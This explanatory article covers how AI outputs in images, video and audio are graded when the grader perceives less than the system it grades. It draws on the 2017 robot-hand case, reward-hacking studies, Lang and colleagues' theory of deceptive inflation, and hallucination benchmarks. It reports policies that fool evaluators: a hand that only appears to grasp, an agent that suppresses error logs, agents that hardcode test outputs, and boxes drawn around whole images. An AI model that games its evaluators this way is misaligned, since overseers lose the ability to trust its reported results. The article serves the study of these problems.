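# Judging Images, Video and Sound When the Judge Perceives Less Than the System It Judges

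## What it means for an overseer to perceive less than the system it judges

AI systems describe photographs, answer questions about video, and generate images, clips and speech. Developers have these outputs graded, and use the grades to pick which output a user gets and to train the next version of the system. The grader, whether a person or another AI model, is the *overseer*. The system it grades is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for the rule a system uses to choose what to do. Problems arise when the overseer cannot check a picture or recording as reliably as the policy can read or produce it. This difference is the *perception gap*. "Perceive" here means recovering facts from an image, video or sound, and implies nothing about experience.

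An early case comes from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were training agents from human judgments instead of a hand-written goal. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The evaluators approved. The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate. They described this as a fix for "this particular problem", and the post includes no general one.

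OpenAI wrote that such agents "trick the evaluators", but the agent did not need to intend any deception. Training made approved movements more frequent, and the evaluators approved this one. The hand also did not need better vision than the people watching it.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper behind the post, leaves out the grasping case, but the researchers had clearly considered what evaluators can see. The standard versions of their simulated robot tasks penalise large torques. They dropped this penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque. They also told their contractors to judge only events they witnessed in the clip. This is sensible advice, but an evaluator who follows it cannot mark down something the camera missed.

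### From a verdict to a reward

The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments compared clips of one to two seconds. They could also call a tie or say they could not tell, and an answer took them three to five seconds on average. A *reward model*, here a small neural network, then learned to predict their choices. It gives every moment of a clip a number, and the numbers add up to a total. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

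exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

A two-point lead in total score gives about an 88% predicted chance of being chosen, and equal totals give 50%. The researchers fitted the network to the recorded choices, then trained the policy to earn a high total from it. This method needs little human effort. For a backflip that OpenAI showed in its post, less than an hour of judging guided about 70 hours of simulated practice.

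If a robot hand grasping an object looks the same on screen as one hovering in front of it, evaluators will pick each about half the time or call a tie, which the method records as half a vote for each. The formula fits these votes best when both movements have the same total reward. The reward then doesn't favour grasping over hovering, and hovering is presumably easier to find by chance.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer was random. Random errors average out over many comparisons, but an obstructed view produces errors that all lean the same way, so more comparisons from the same camera only reinforce the mistake in the reward model. DeepMind (2020) later used the grasping case as an example of a reward model going wrong because the human feedback behind it was wrong.

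*Vision-language models* (VLMs), which take images or video together with text and answer in text, have since taken over much of the judging. *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested an early generation of them in three formats: a score from 1 to 5, a choice between two responses, and a ranking of several. A model that does this work is called a *judge*, and it also serves as a reward model when developers use its scores in training.

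In the usual form of training, the policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the goal as the average reward minus a penalty, which is β times the distance between the policy's output probabilities and those of a reference version. The penalty limits how far the policy can drift from that reference. They use *reward hacking* to mean training that moves the policy towards outputs the evaluator scores highly while the outputs get worse by the standard the developers intended. A perception gap makes this more likely, because a flaw the overseer cannot perceive does not lower the policy's reward.

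The clearest examples still come from robotics. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained VLMs to watch a video of a robot attempting a task and score the attempt from 1 to 5. In its simulated tasks, more accurate reward models produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a failure similar to that of the 2017 hand. It trained a robot policy to open a middle drawer, using rewards from Robometer, a visual reward model that receives eight frames of each attempt. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened a different drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. When the reward came from the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose and wrong-drawer failures did not. On a physical robot, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

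### Three causes of a wrong verdict

A *hallucination* is a claim in an output that the image, video or audio does not support, such as a mention of a statue in a park that contains only trees. A claim is *grounded* when it depends on what the material contains, and the same is true of a judge's verdict. A judge that always prefers the longer of two captions may well pick the right one, but its verdict is ungrounded because it would have picked the same caption if the photograph had shown something else.

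A judge may reach a flawed verdict because it never received the deciding evidence, because it misread that evidence, or because it read the evidence correctly but did not use it.

The robot hand is a case of missing evidence, which theorists model as partial observation. The flat picture had too little depth information to show whether the hand was on the object or in front of it, and the white lines added some. Evidence was also missing in *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate desktop software. Its VLM judge wrongly passed steps that looked successful in the action history when a window change had hidden the true state of the screen. It also wrongly failed completed steps whose results the agent had then minimised out of view. Sometimes the mismatch is deliberate. In one task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the robot policy used a camera on its gripper,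 while the VLM grader received third-person views, which the researchers chose to make grading simpler.

A judge cannot be given all of a long video. In *PlaylistEval*, Islam and Song (2026) asked judges to compare answers about video collections of roughly 100 hours, giving each judge 128 frames. They inspected 100 pairs that the four strongest judges had got wrong. In about 61%, the search step had never found the deciding passage. In another 15%, it had found the right half-minute, but the sampled frames missed the moment. In about 16%, the judge had the evidence but other retrieved passages misled it, and in about 6% it misread a legible frame, such as one with handwriting.

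Those shares come from a setting built to make evidence hard to find, so they should not be applied to a judge looking at a single photograph. They may also overstate how well the judges use the evidence they receive. When Islam and Song narrowed the material to the two relevant segments, about an hour in all, the accuracy of one weaker judge, Qwen-3.7-Flash, rose only from 67.5% to 73.6%. But a sample of 128 frames can still miss a moment within an hour, so the split between missing and misused evidence remains uncertain.

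Misreading is easier to isolate with a still image. In one task from *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), people and vision language models (VLMs) counted the blocks of each colour in a three-dimensional arrangement. People got every count right 93.3% of the time, so the images contained enough information to do the task. The best VLM got 7.2%. Qwen3.5-27B scored 3.0%, but 52.4% when the researchers showed the same blocks as flat, separately visible tiles. A judge with this weakness would be little use for checking a caption such as "four red blocks".

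A judge can perceive an error correctly and still not account for it in the score. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) noticed VLM judges naming an error in their written justification and then giving a score that ignored it. To see how often this happened, they had a second model check the justifications of a Gemini judge. Counting the errors mentioned only in the justifications improved detection slightly, and more when the judge scored one output alone than when it compared two. If a justification names an error, the judge clearly had that information, but the absence of a mention doesn't prove that the judge missed the error.

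Different causes of a bad verdict need different fixes. Another camera angle or more frames will help a judge that lacks evidence, but not one that miscounts blocks in plain view. The cause is seldom clear from the verdict alone. In Luo and colleagues' tests, Robometer's scores barely separated successful attempts from wrong-drawer failures. Those scores don't show whether Robometer failed to see which drawer had moved or gave that fact too little weight.

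### Text about a picture, and the picture itself

Overseers of these systems judge two kinds of output. One is text about an image or recording, such as a caption, an answer to a question or a summary of a meeting. The other is generated images, video or speech, or the physical behaviour of a robot.

When judging text about an image, the judge receives both and has to decide whether the image supports the claims in the text. Khan and colleagues planted errors in such text, one of which changes a dalmatian on the grass to a labrador. The altered sentence is as fluent as the original, and only the photograph shows that it is false. When a system generates an image from a text instruction, the judge has to perceive the output. Their examples of errors in generated images include a shadow that points towards the light. The judge has no original image for comparison, so it has to notice the shadow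 unprompted and know enough about light to recognise the fault.

An overseer who judges a robot's physical behaviour from video cannot see anything the camera missed, however carefully they watch. A generated clip does not have this problem, because the clip itself is what is being judged, and a sufficiently patient overseer could go through it frame by frame.

Text generally allows checks that pictures and sound often lack. If a summary quotes a contract, a few lines of code can search the contract for the quoted words. If a model writes a program, someone can run it. In a survey, Wang and colleagues describe a family of training methods that take their reward from unit tests and mathematics checkers rather than a judge's opinion. These checks can be gamed, and the same survey reports coding agents that write the expected test outputs straight into their programs. Even so, a test can detect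 a failure without relying on a judge's perception.

Most claims about a video can be checked only by something that can watch the video and make out what it shows. The reference answers in Islam and Song's benchmark cite the video and the minute and second for every claim. This narrows the search, but something must still interpret those seconds, and the researchers used another vision-language model for that. Simulated robots are the main exception. Luo and colleagues' simulator tracked every joint, which doesn't happen in a real kitchen, so they could define success as the middle drawer standing open by at least 54 millimetres.

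Some visual tasks can be scored automatically. For example, a program can measure how much the box a model draws around an object overlaps the correct one. But models can exploit such scoring, and Wang and colleagues report some that raised their hit rates by drawing boxes around the entire image.

### A gap that changes with the task

No single number describes how well an overseer perceives. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested six leading general-purpose systems on 55 benchmarks and compared the results with published human scores where these existed. The table gives some of their figures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

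| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solving mathematics problems from figures | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 |
| Telling apart fine visual details | 86.1 | 96.5 |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Locating a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 95.0 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 |

This model could plausibly judge whether another system had transcribed a street sign correctly, but it would be a poor choice for checking a pathology report. The rows come from different benchmarks, so part of the variation between them reflects how hard each benchmark is.

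*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) kept only questions that three annotators had all answered correctly, then removed those that current models found too easy. GPT-6 Astra solved 65.4% of the remaining colour questions and 27.5% of the counting questions, compared with the 82.7 for counting in the table. Because of how the questions were selected, 27.5% doesn't measure the model's general counting ability, although the scoring was lenient and counted a question as solved if one of three tries was right. That counting was harder than colour is more informative than the exact scores. No model tested did better on counting than GPT-6 Astra, while the best reached 69.2% on colour. An overseer could therefore be good enough to confirm that the cars in a picture are red, but not that there are eleven of them.

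VLMs are also weak at judging timing. In *What's the Catch?* (2026), people noticed that events in a video were out of order, or otherwise wrong in time, in 75.0% to 91.7% of cases depending on the dataset, while no VLM passed 70% on the same clips. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), five human annotators caught 97% of temporal anomalies and 93% of spatial ones, while the models were strong on spatial anomalies and weak on temporal ones. In *Moment-Video* (2026), models could often describe a brief action but did worst at counting how many times it occurred.

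People are not always the better overseers. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the leading models are better than young adults at telling AI-generated portraits from photographs. Even on the three-dimensional tests where VLMs failed badly at counting blocks, *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* found the best of them more accurate than people at deciding whether an object would fit into a given container.

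## Theory: what training rewards when the overseer sees only part

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically how training changes when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. They changed only that assumption in the usual theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or training on human comparisons. Their examples use software logs, but the mathematics applies equally to a camera view.

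### The return the evaluator imagines

In the model, the world passes through a sequence of states, each with a reward. The rewards in a sequence add up to its true return, G. A policy's average true return is J, which training ought to maximise. The policy sees every state in full, but the evaluator gets only an observation of each state, such as a log message or a video frame, and several states can produce the same observation.

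The evaluator knows that the observations are incomplete. They assign a probability to each sequence of states that could have produced them, and value the observations at the average return weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a good run worth 10 and a bad run worth −2 leave identical logs, and the evaluator thinks the good run is 75% likely. They value the log at 7, so both runs get credit for 7.

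The evaluator then compares pairs of logs, favouring the one they value more highly. The learning algorithm treats these choices as judgments about the full sequences of states. With unlimited comparisons, it recovers the evaluator's estimates, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Lang and colleagues write this apparent return as G_obs and its average for a policy as J_obs, which training maximises instead of J.

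The *overestimation error* of a sequence is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, and the *underestimation error* is the amount by which its apparent return falls short. In the example, the evaluator overestimates the bad run by 9 and underestimates the good run by 3.

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, both relative to a reference policy, for which they take a truly optimal one:

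- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference, and a higher apparent return.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower average underestimation error than the reference, and a lower true return.

In the podcast episode *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (Filan, 2024), Emmons, a co-author, illustrated deceptive inflation and overjustification with a child told to clean the house. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Repeatedly carrying the broom past the parents to show that work is under way is overjustification, because it slows the cleaning and interrupts the parents' television watching. Neither definition requires intent, and Emmons said the team deliberately left out the agent's mental processes.

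The paper's main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. It can install CUDA with normal logging, install it with a command that suppresses error messages, or stop after the drivers. Success is worth 11, stopping is worth 1, and a logged failure is worth −4. If a hidden failure is worth −5 and the chance of success is 50%, the true average return is 3.5 with normal logging and 3 with errors suppressed.

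A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping. If the evaluator thinks the two are equally likely, they value that log at −2. Suppressing errors then appears to return 4.5, compared with 3.5 for normal logging, so training selects it. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to believe that more than five in six such logs come from hidden failures.

An evaluator's suspicion can also make the agent behave worse. If the install succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that a quiet log conceals a failure values stopping at −4.4. Attempting the install with full logging has an average return of −2.5, both true and apparent, so the trained policy makes a fully logged attempt that will probably fail, which is an example of overjustification.

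### Why one of the two failures must appear

The paper's central theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Under this assumption, if one policy is best by apparent return but not by true return, and another is best by true return but not by apparent return, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the second.

The proof rests on one identity. For any sequence, at least one of the two errors is zero, so overestimation minus underestimation always equals apparent return minus true return. The same holds for a policy's averages:

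average overestimation − average underestimation = J_obs − J.

The trained policy has a higher apparent return (J_obs) and a lower true return (J) than the truly best policy, so its gap J_obs − J is larger. This gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the trained policy must produce more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation together with a higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower true return is overjustification.

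The theorem follows largely from its definitions, and it does not establish how large the loss will be. It also excludes ties, such as when a robot hand looks the same whether it is hovering or grasping. But if grasping sometimes fails visibly, hovering has the higher apparent return and the theorem applies.

A policy can look better than it is and still be the best one available. Lang and colleagues construct cases where this happens, and others where an inferior policy looks worse than it is.

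Sometimes no set of answers from the evaluator can make training favour the best action. In another of the paper's examples, two outcomes look identical, but one is better. The action that leads to the better one occasionally produces a third outcome, which looks different. If training favours the shared appearance, the policy picks the worse action, because that action produces the appearance every time. If training favours the third outcome, the policy goes there instead.

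People face similar ambiguities in practice. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), nine raters read text from agents that had promised to read files one at a time. The raters could not reliably tell from the text whether an agent had done so or had opened all the files in one batch.

### When feedback still reveals the true return

Part of the problem is that the algorithm wrongly assumes the evaluator saw everything. Lang and colleagues asked how much it could learn if it knew the evaluator's exact beliefs. Those beliefs form a table, B, with a row for each sequence of observations and a column for each sequence of states. If G lists the true return of each state sequence, the algorithm can learn B·G from the evaluator's choices, again up to a constant. B·G contains one weighted average of the true returns for each row of B, and the algorithm has to work back from these averages to the returns.

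Some changes to G leave every average as it was, for instance by raising the return of one run and lowering that of another with the same log. Mathematicians call the set of such changes the kernel of B. Many of them are impossible, however, because a return has to be a sum of rewards attached to states. The changes that remain possible make up what Lang and colleagues call the *ambiguity*:

ker B ∩ im Γ,

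where Γ is the map from state rewards to returns, and im Γ is the set of returns it can produce. If this set contains only zero, the feedback determines the true return up to a constant. If it contains anything else, two evaluators who want different things would give identical answers, and no amount of data could tell them apart.

In one example, the ambiguity can be resolved. An agent installs Python and then NumPy, a numerical library. A successful NumPy install leaves no message, so it looks the same as skipping the step. Other runs pass through the same states but leave unambiguous logs, which together determine the value of skipping. The value of a silent success can then be worked out from the average of the two.

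It doesn't vanish in the CUDA example. A successful install leaves the same log with or without error suppression, so the feedback gives only the average value of the two cases. A return function that assigns an enormous value to success with suppression fits every answer the evaluator could give, and a policy trained on it would suppress errors.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had missed the best policy. Given the simulated evaluator's exact beliefs, the correction found the best policy in three of them, although the researchers attributed one success to luck because ambiguity remained. They also proved that without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. When ambiguity remains, some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF.

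### An illustration with catch rates

The following numbers are invented. A policy describes video clips and can add an extra detail to its description. The detail is false half the time. It earns +1 if the judge lets it pass and costs 3 if the judge catches it as false. The judge never objects to a true detail and catches a false one with probability d, the *catch rate*. The judge therefore catches d/2 of all added details, and the expected reward for adding one is

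(1 − d/2) × 1 − (d/2) × 3 = 1 − 2d.

Leaving the detail out has a reward of 0, so adding it raises the expected reward whenever d is below 0.5. The expected reward for adding it is −0.8 when d = 0.9, so training discourages extra details, but +0.4 when d = 0.3, so training encourages them. A judge that caught every false detail would give −1. If that is the true return, the judge with d = 0.3 overvalues the average detail by 1.4, and a policy that adds such details shows deceptive inflation relative to one that leaves them out.

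Judges tend to be better at checking some things than others, so suppose the catch rate depends on the kind of detail.

| Kind of detail | Catch rate | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of an object | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Order of two events | 0.3 | +0.4 |
| Number of objects | 0.1 | +0.8 |

A policy with unlimited space would learn to add details about order and number and leave out colours. If it has room for only one detail, it must choose among the three kinds. Common training algorithms make an output more frequent when its reward is above the average for the policy's current outputs. Starting from equal shares, that average is about 0.13, so details about colour become rarer and the other two kinds more common. Once the average passes 0.4, details about order become rarer too, even though including one still earns more reward than adding no detail. Eventually the policy adds only details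 about number. The same judge then catches 10% of the policy's false details, down from 43% at the start.

The catch rate d also affects how much the policy gains from being accurate. If a fraction q of details is false, the expected reward is 1 − 4qd. Reducing q by ten percentage points raises the expected reward by 0.36 for colours but only 0.04 for numbers. The policy favours the kind of detail with the lowest product of q and d. Here that is the kind with the lowest catch rate, but only because all three kinds are false equally often. Otherwise, it could be a kind the policy usually gets right.

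Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a broader result by adapting a 1991 model by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers shift effort towards tasks their employer can measure. In Wang and Huang's version, an agent with limited resources puts too little effort into any aspect of quality the evaluation doesn't cover. They call this inevitable, but their proof assumes that the evaluation partly determines how the agent divides its effort. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) is more cautious. It argues that a rising score can accompany better, unchanged or worse results, so researchers should measure how far the score diverges from the results in each case. The illustration fits that view, since training on the same judge discourages unreliable colour claims and encourages unreliable counts.

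*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) studies training with a checker that makes random errors, and its conclusion seems at first to contradict the illustration. The direction of learning depends on the checker's chance of accepting a right answer minus its chance of accepting a wrong one. If the difference is positive, wrong answers die out and the errors only slow learning down. Experiments on Python programming tasks, with artificial checker errors, reproduced the predicted turning point at zero. A judge that accepts all true details and 70% of false ones scores 0.3 on this measure, yet training with such a judge rewards adding details that are false half the time.

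The results differ because the policies have different options. Rad and colleagues' policy can shift from wrong answers to right ones, while the policy in the illustration can only add or omit details, without distinguishing true ones from false ones. A real captioning system probably does some of both, so the same judge could make its captions more accurate about what the judge can see and more detailed about what the judge can't.

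### How real judges depart from the model

The theory fits best when evidence never reached the judge, as with a reward model that receives eight frames of a robot's movement. It fits less well when a vision-language model miscounts blocks in plain view. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the theory to evaluators who receive everything but misunderstand some of it. In this version, the evaluator holds beliefs about *features*, such as whether the hand has grasped the ball, instead of assigning probabilities to entire histories.

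The true return is still recoverable if the evaluator's beliefs, taken over all observations, span the combinations of features that can occur. Nobody has an exact list of the features a person uses, but Lang and Forré show that a broader model can replace the true one if it can represent every return and every pattern of feedback the true one allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they have not tested this.

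Some judges don't have a stable belief to model. Khan and colleagues saw vision-language judges name an error and then ignore it in the score, so knowing what such a judge has perceived would not be enough to predict its verdict. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) confirmed in a human study that people's preferences also depend partly on how capable they think the agent is. A label may therefore reflect an expectation about the agent as well as a judgment of the behaviour on screen.

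The theorem also assumes that the evaluator's beliefs stay the same while the policy changes. Lang and colleagues show that the problem would disappear for an ideal reasoner who knew the policy exactly, because apparent and true average returns would then be equal. In the illustration with d = 0.3, such an evaluator would know that many of the details that pass are false and would value each at about −0.65 instead of +1. The average reward would then be −1, the true figure. But the evaluator would have to redo this calculation every time training changed the policy. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that a person can keep their beliefs calibrated if they know how the environment works, the initial policy and the rule that updates it, but paid labelers know none of these in detail.

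In the podcast, Filan pointed out that beliefs and policy also influence each other. The system overjustifies when the evaluator expects deception and deceives when the evaluator expects honesty. He wondered whether overjustification was so bad, since it keeps people informed. Emmons agreed that it could be seen as a drawback of being cautious.

A frozen AI judge is closer than a person to the theory's fixed evaluator, because a person can grow more suspicious over time. The AI judge's accuracy can still change with the outputs it receives. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of imperfect automatic checkers for language models, reports one checker whose rate of rejecting wrong answers fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the system producing the answers grew stronger. No system in that comparison was trained against the checker, so the drop doesn't show a policy learning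 to find the checker's weak spots.

Training in practice also stops well short of the optimum in the theorem, which assumes unlimited comparisons and the highest possible apparent return. Emmons told Filan that the team had not analysed how training reaches that point. Their proof covers any policy that looks better than the reference but is actually worse, however far training has gone. A half-trained policy that looks and is worse than the reference may show neither failure.

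Whether a policy learns to exploit a judge's flaw depends on how often it encounters the flaw and how reliably exploiting it earns reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic problems in which the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When another such flaw worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to exploit it.

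*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) offers some evidence against the drift in the illustration. It examined training on real software tests that let some faulty programs through, and the share of faulty programs that passed did not grow during training. Close to half of the reward given through gaps in the tests went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on a predictable set of tasks, which matches the idea of pockets with low catch rates.

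Lang and colleagues assume that the policy sees everything, but systems that describe images misread them too. Emmons and colleagues let both the person and the AI see only part of the situation, and let the AI's actions affect what the person observes. They prove that even an assistant with exactly the person's goals must sometimes take an action that hides information, for instance because the action signals something more important to the person, so hidden evidence does not prove a bad objective. Lang and colleagues also leave out systems that directly report on their own work, so their model does not cover a policy that sways the judge with the wording of its answer.

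## Hallucination benchmarks and how their answers are checked

The catch rates in the illustration above were hypothetical. Measuring how often a real system makes false claims about images requires a way to decide which claims are false. Having people inspect the image again for every answer would be slow, so the main hallucination benchmarks use labels or descriptions that people made once for each image, in advance. A program or a text-only language model then compares the system's answers with those labels or descriptions.

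This lets a checker that cannot process images grade systems that can, but only on claims about things the annotators recorded.

### Matching captions to labelled objects

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* and used it to test captions of photographs from MSCOCO, a public collection. People had already marked objects of 80 kinds in these photographs and written reference captions for them.

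To score a caption, a program splits it into words, makes them singular and uses a list of synonyms to convert them into the 80 object names, so that "player" becomes "person". It then lists the objects that are really in the photograph, using both the annotators' labels and the reference captions. An object that the caption names but this list lacks counts as a hallucination. CHAIR has two versions:

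- per object: hallucinated objects divided by all objects mentioned
- per caption: captions with at least one hallucinated object divided by all captions

One model described a photograph as a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but there was no bench. One of the three objects in the caption was false, so its hallucination score was 0.33 per object and 1 per caption. CIDEr, a standard measure of similarity to human captions, gave it 0.87, but gave only 0.54 to another model's caption that left out the bench and was entirely correct.

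Rohrbach and colleagues also found that, compared with ordinary training, training models directly to raise their CIDEr scores increased the share of captions with a hallucinated object in three of five models. In one, the share rose from 8.4% to 13.6% while the CIDEr score improved from 107.6 to 117.2.

CHAIR depends on how complete its list of the objects in each image is. MSCOCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, although people call both "table", and caption writers leave out many objects. When Rohrbach and colleagues used only the labels or only the captions, the measured hallucination rate went up because the program counted true mentions as hallucinations.

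CHAIR doesn't check claims about anything outside its 80 kinds of object, or most details of the objects within those kinds. It doesn't count calling a spectator a player as an error, since both are people. It would also miss Khan and colleagues' change of a dalmatian to a labrador, because its list has only "dog".

The score also depends on how the request is worded. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA, an early open VLM, for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description" of the same kind of photograph. Its per-object hallucination rate rose from 10.5% to 18.8%, and its captions became about 40% longer. The longer captions may really have been less accurate, but a comparison between two systems is hard to interpret if one writes much more than the other. The system with the lowest rate in these tests also wrote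 the shortest captions.

A later measure, ALOHa, removes CHAIR's limit of 80 objects. According to *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025), it uses a language model to extract the objects in a caption, then compares them by meaning with objects from reference captions or an automatic detector. It still needs one of these sources as a reference. Researchers also still use CHAIR. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, applies it to the responses of models asked to describe an image in detail.

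### Yes-or-no questions about objects

Li and colleagues replaced captions with direct questions, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", in their benchmark POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). The usual version has 500 MSCOCO photographs with six questions each. The right answer is yes for the three questions about objects that annotators labelled in the photograph, and no for the three about objects they didn't label. A program only has to find "yes" or "no" in the model's response.

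About half of the objects that models hallucinated in captions were among the ten most common in MSCOCO. Li and colleagues therefore made three versions of POPE. The absent objects are random in one version and common in another. The hardest version, called adversarial, uses absent objects that often appear alongside those in the photograph, such as a keyboard when the photograph shows a mouse.

Li and colleagues gave weak evidence that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. They found that LLaVA's score hardly changed when they reworded the question. But POPE's main measure is F1, which combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of objects in the image for which the model answers yes. A model that always answers yes gets an F1 of 66.7 however the question is worded. LLaVA answered yes at least 95% of the time with the standard wording, and its four scores were between 66.7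 and 68.7.

Newer models do far better. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, measured accuracies of 94% to 98% on POPE for seven open-weight VLMs. With so few errors left, mistakes in the labels start to matter.

For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-examine all 500 photographs and agree on new labels. For questions originally labelled yes, 9.3% of the labels were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. Annotators had labelled a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. For questions originally labelled no, 1.7% of the labels were wrong, often because annotators had overlooked something small, such as a person behind glass. Another 4.3% were ambiguous, for example because it was unclear whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

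Correcting the labels changed the models' ranking. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 by average F1, while InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. On the random version, the number of "yes" answers counted as wrong nearly doubled for most models. Under the old labels, a model that mistook the scooter for a motorcycle got credit because the annotators had made the same mistake.

*SpecLook* (2026), which presents a faster way for models to inspect images, is a more recent example. Under POPE's original labels, 234 of the answers its system gave after a single view of the image were wrong. Under Neuhaus and Hein's labels, 137 of those were right and another 41 were to ambiguous questions, so at most 56, or about a quarter, were clear mistakes.

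Correcting the labels does not make the questions harder, and many models already answered more than 90% of both kinds of question correctly. Neuhaus and Hein recommend adding other tests, such as DASH-B, which has a similar format but uses harder absent objects. *DASH* (2025), which introduced DASH-B, also found many doubtful labels among the remaining errors on POPE and called POPE saturated.

### Right answers without the object

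Even when every label is correct, a model can correctly answer "yes" without perceiving the object. It may guess that a photograph of a kitchen includes an oven because kitchens usually have one. Lan and colleagues tested for this by removing parts of the image while leaving the question unchanged.

A VLM converts an image into numerical units called tokens before its language component processes them. When Lan and colleagues randomly deleted 75% of these tokens, POPE accuracy fell by only about 3% for two of the models, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. They acknowledge that this result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the image encoder has already mixed information from different parts of the picture. The remaining tokens may therefore describe some of what the deleted ones covered.

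They also degraded the image itself, before any mixing could occur. Accuracy for Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 96% to 81% with 75% of the picture blacked out, and to 50%, the same as guessing, with no image. The models clearly used the image but could answer most questions with a small part of it.

The next tests used only questions about objects that were present. When Lan and colleagues blacked out the object along its exact outline, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered yes 90% of the time, down from 96%. The black shape may have revealed what the object was. Covering the whole rectangle around the object, which hides the outline, reduced the rate to 74%.

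Finally, they used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated. The correct answer was now "no", but the six models in this test still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. Some photographs may have contained a second object of the same kind, which would make "yes" correct. The replacement is still better evidence than the blackout because it removes both the object and its outline.

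Lan and colleagues also gave the models the option of answering "unknown". With no image at all, six of the seven never chose it.

The experiment tested open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest commercial systems may behave differently. It still shows that a model can score well on POPE by recognising the type of scene. The adversarial questions penalise some of this guessing, but POPE doesn't change the object and check whether the answer changes with it.

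### Pairing questions with altered images

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier benchmark, contains 165 original images, including charts, maps and optical illusions, and 181 versions edited by people. The edits changed objects, colours or text, or flipped the image, so that the right answer to a question could change. The benchmark's 1,129 questions are all yes-or-no.

A model can answer some questions without using the image. For example, it may know from its training whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, but its answer from memory will be wrong if the question is about a map edited to show otherwise. Guan and colleagues' strictest measure for a question, *question pair accuracy*, gives credit only if the model is right for every version of the image. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer each time, so it gets no credit when the correct answer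 changes between versions.

GPT-4 graded the responses from text alone. It received the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and labelled the response correct, incorrect or unclear. Its labels varied between runs, so Guan and colleagues averaged the results of three runs. When people graded two models' responses by hand, their results differed very little from GPT-4's. The task was easy because GPT-4 only had to work out whether a response meant yes or no.

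On HallusionBench, GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, reached 31.42% question pair accuracy in 2023, and every other model tested was below 16%. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 64.1, GPT-5.2 65.2, Gemini 3 Pro 68.6 and Qwen3.5 71.4, according to the Hugging Face model page *Qwen3.5 397B A17B*. The rise since 2023 may be smaller than these numbers suggest, because HallusionBench has several accuracy measures, and question pair accuracy is generally lower than the plain share of correct answers.

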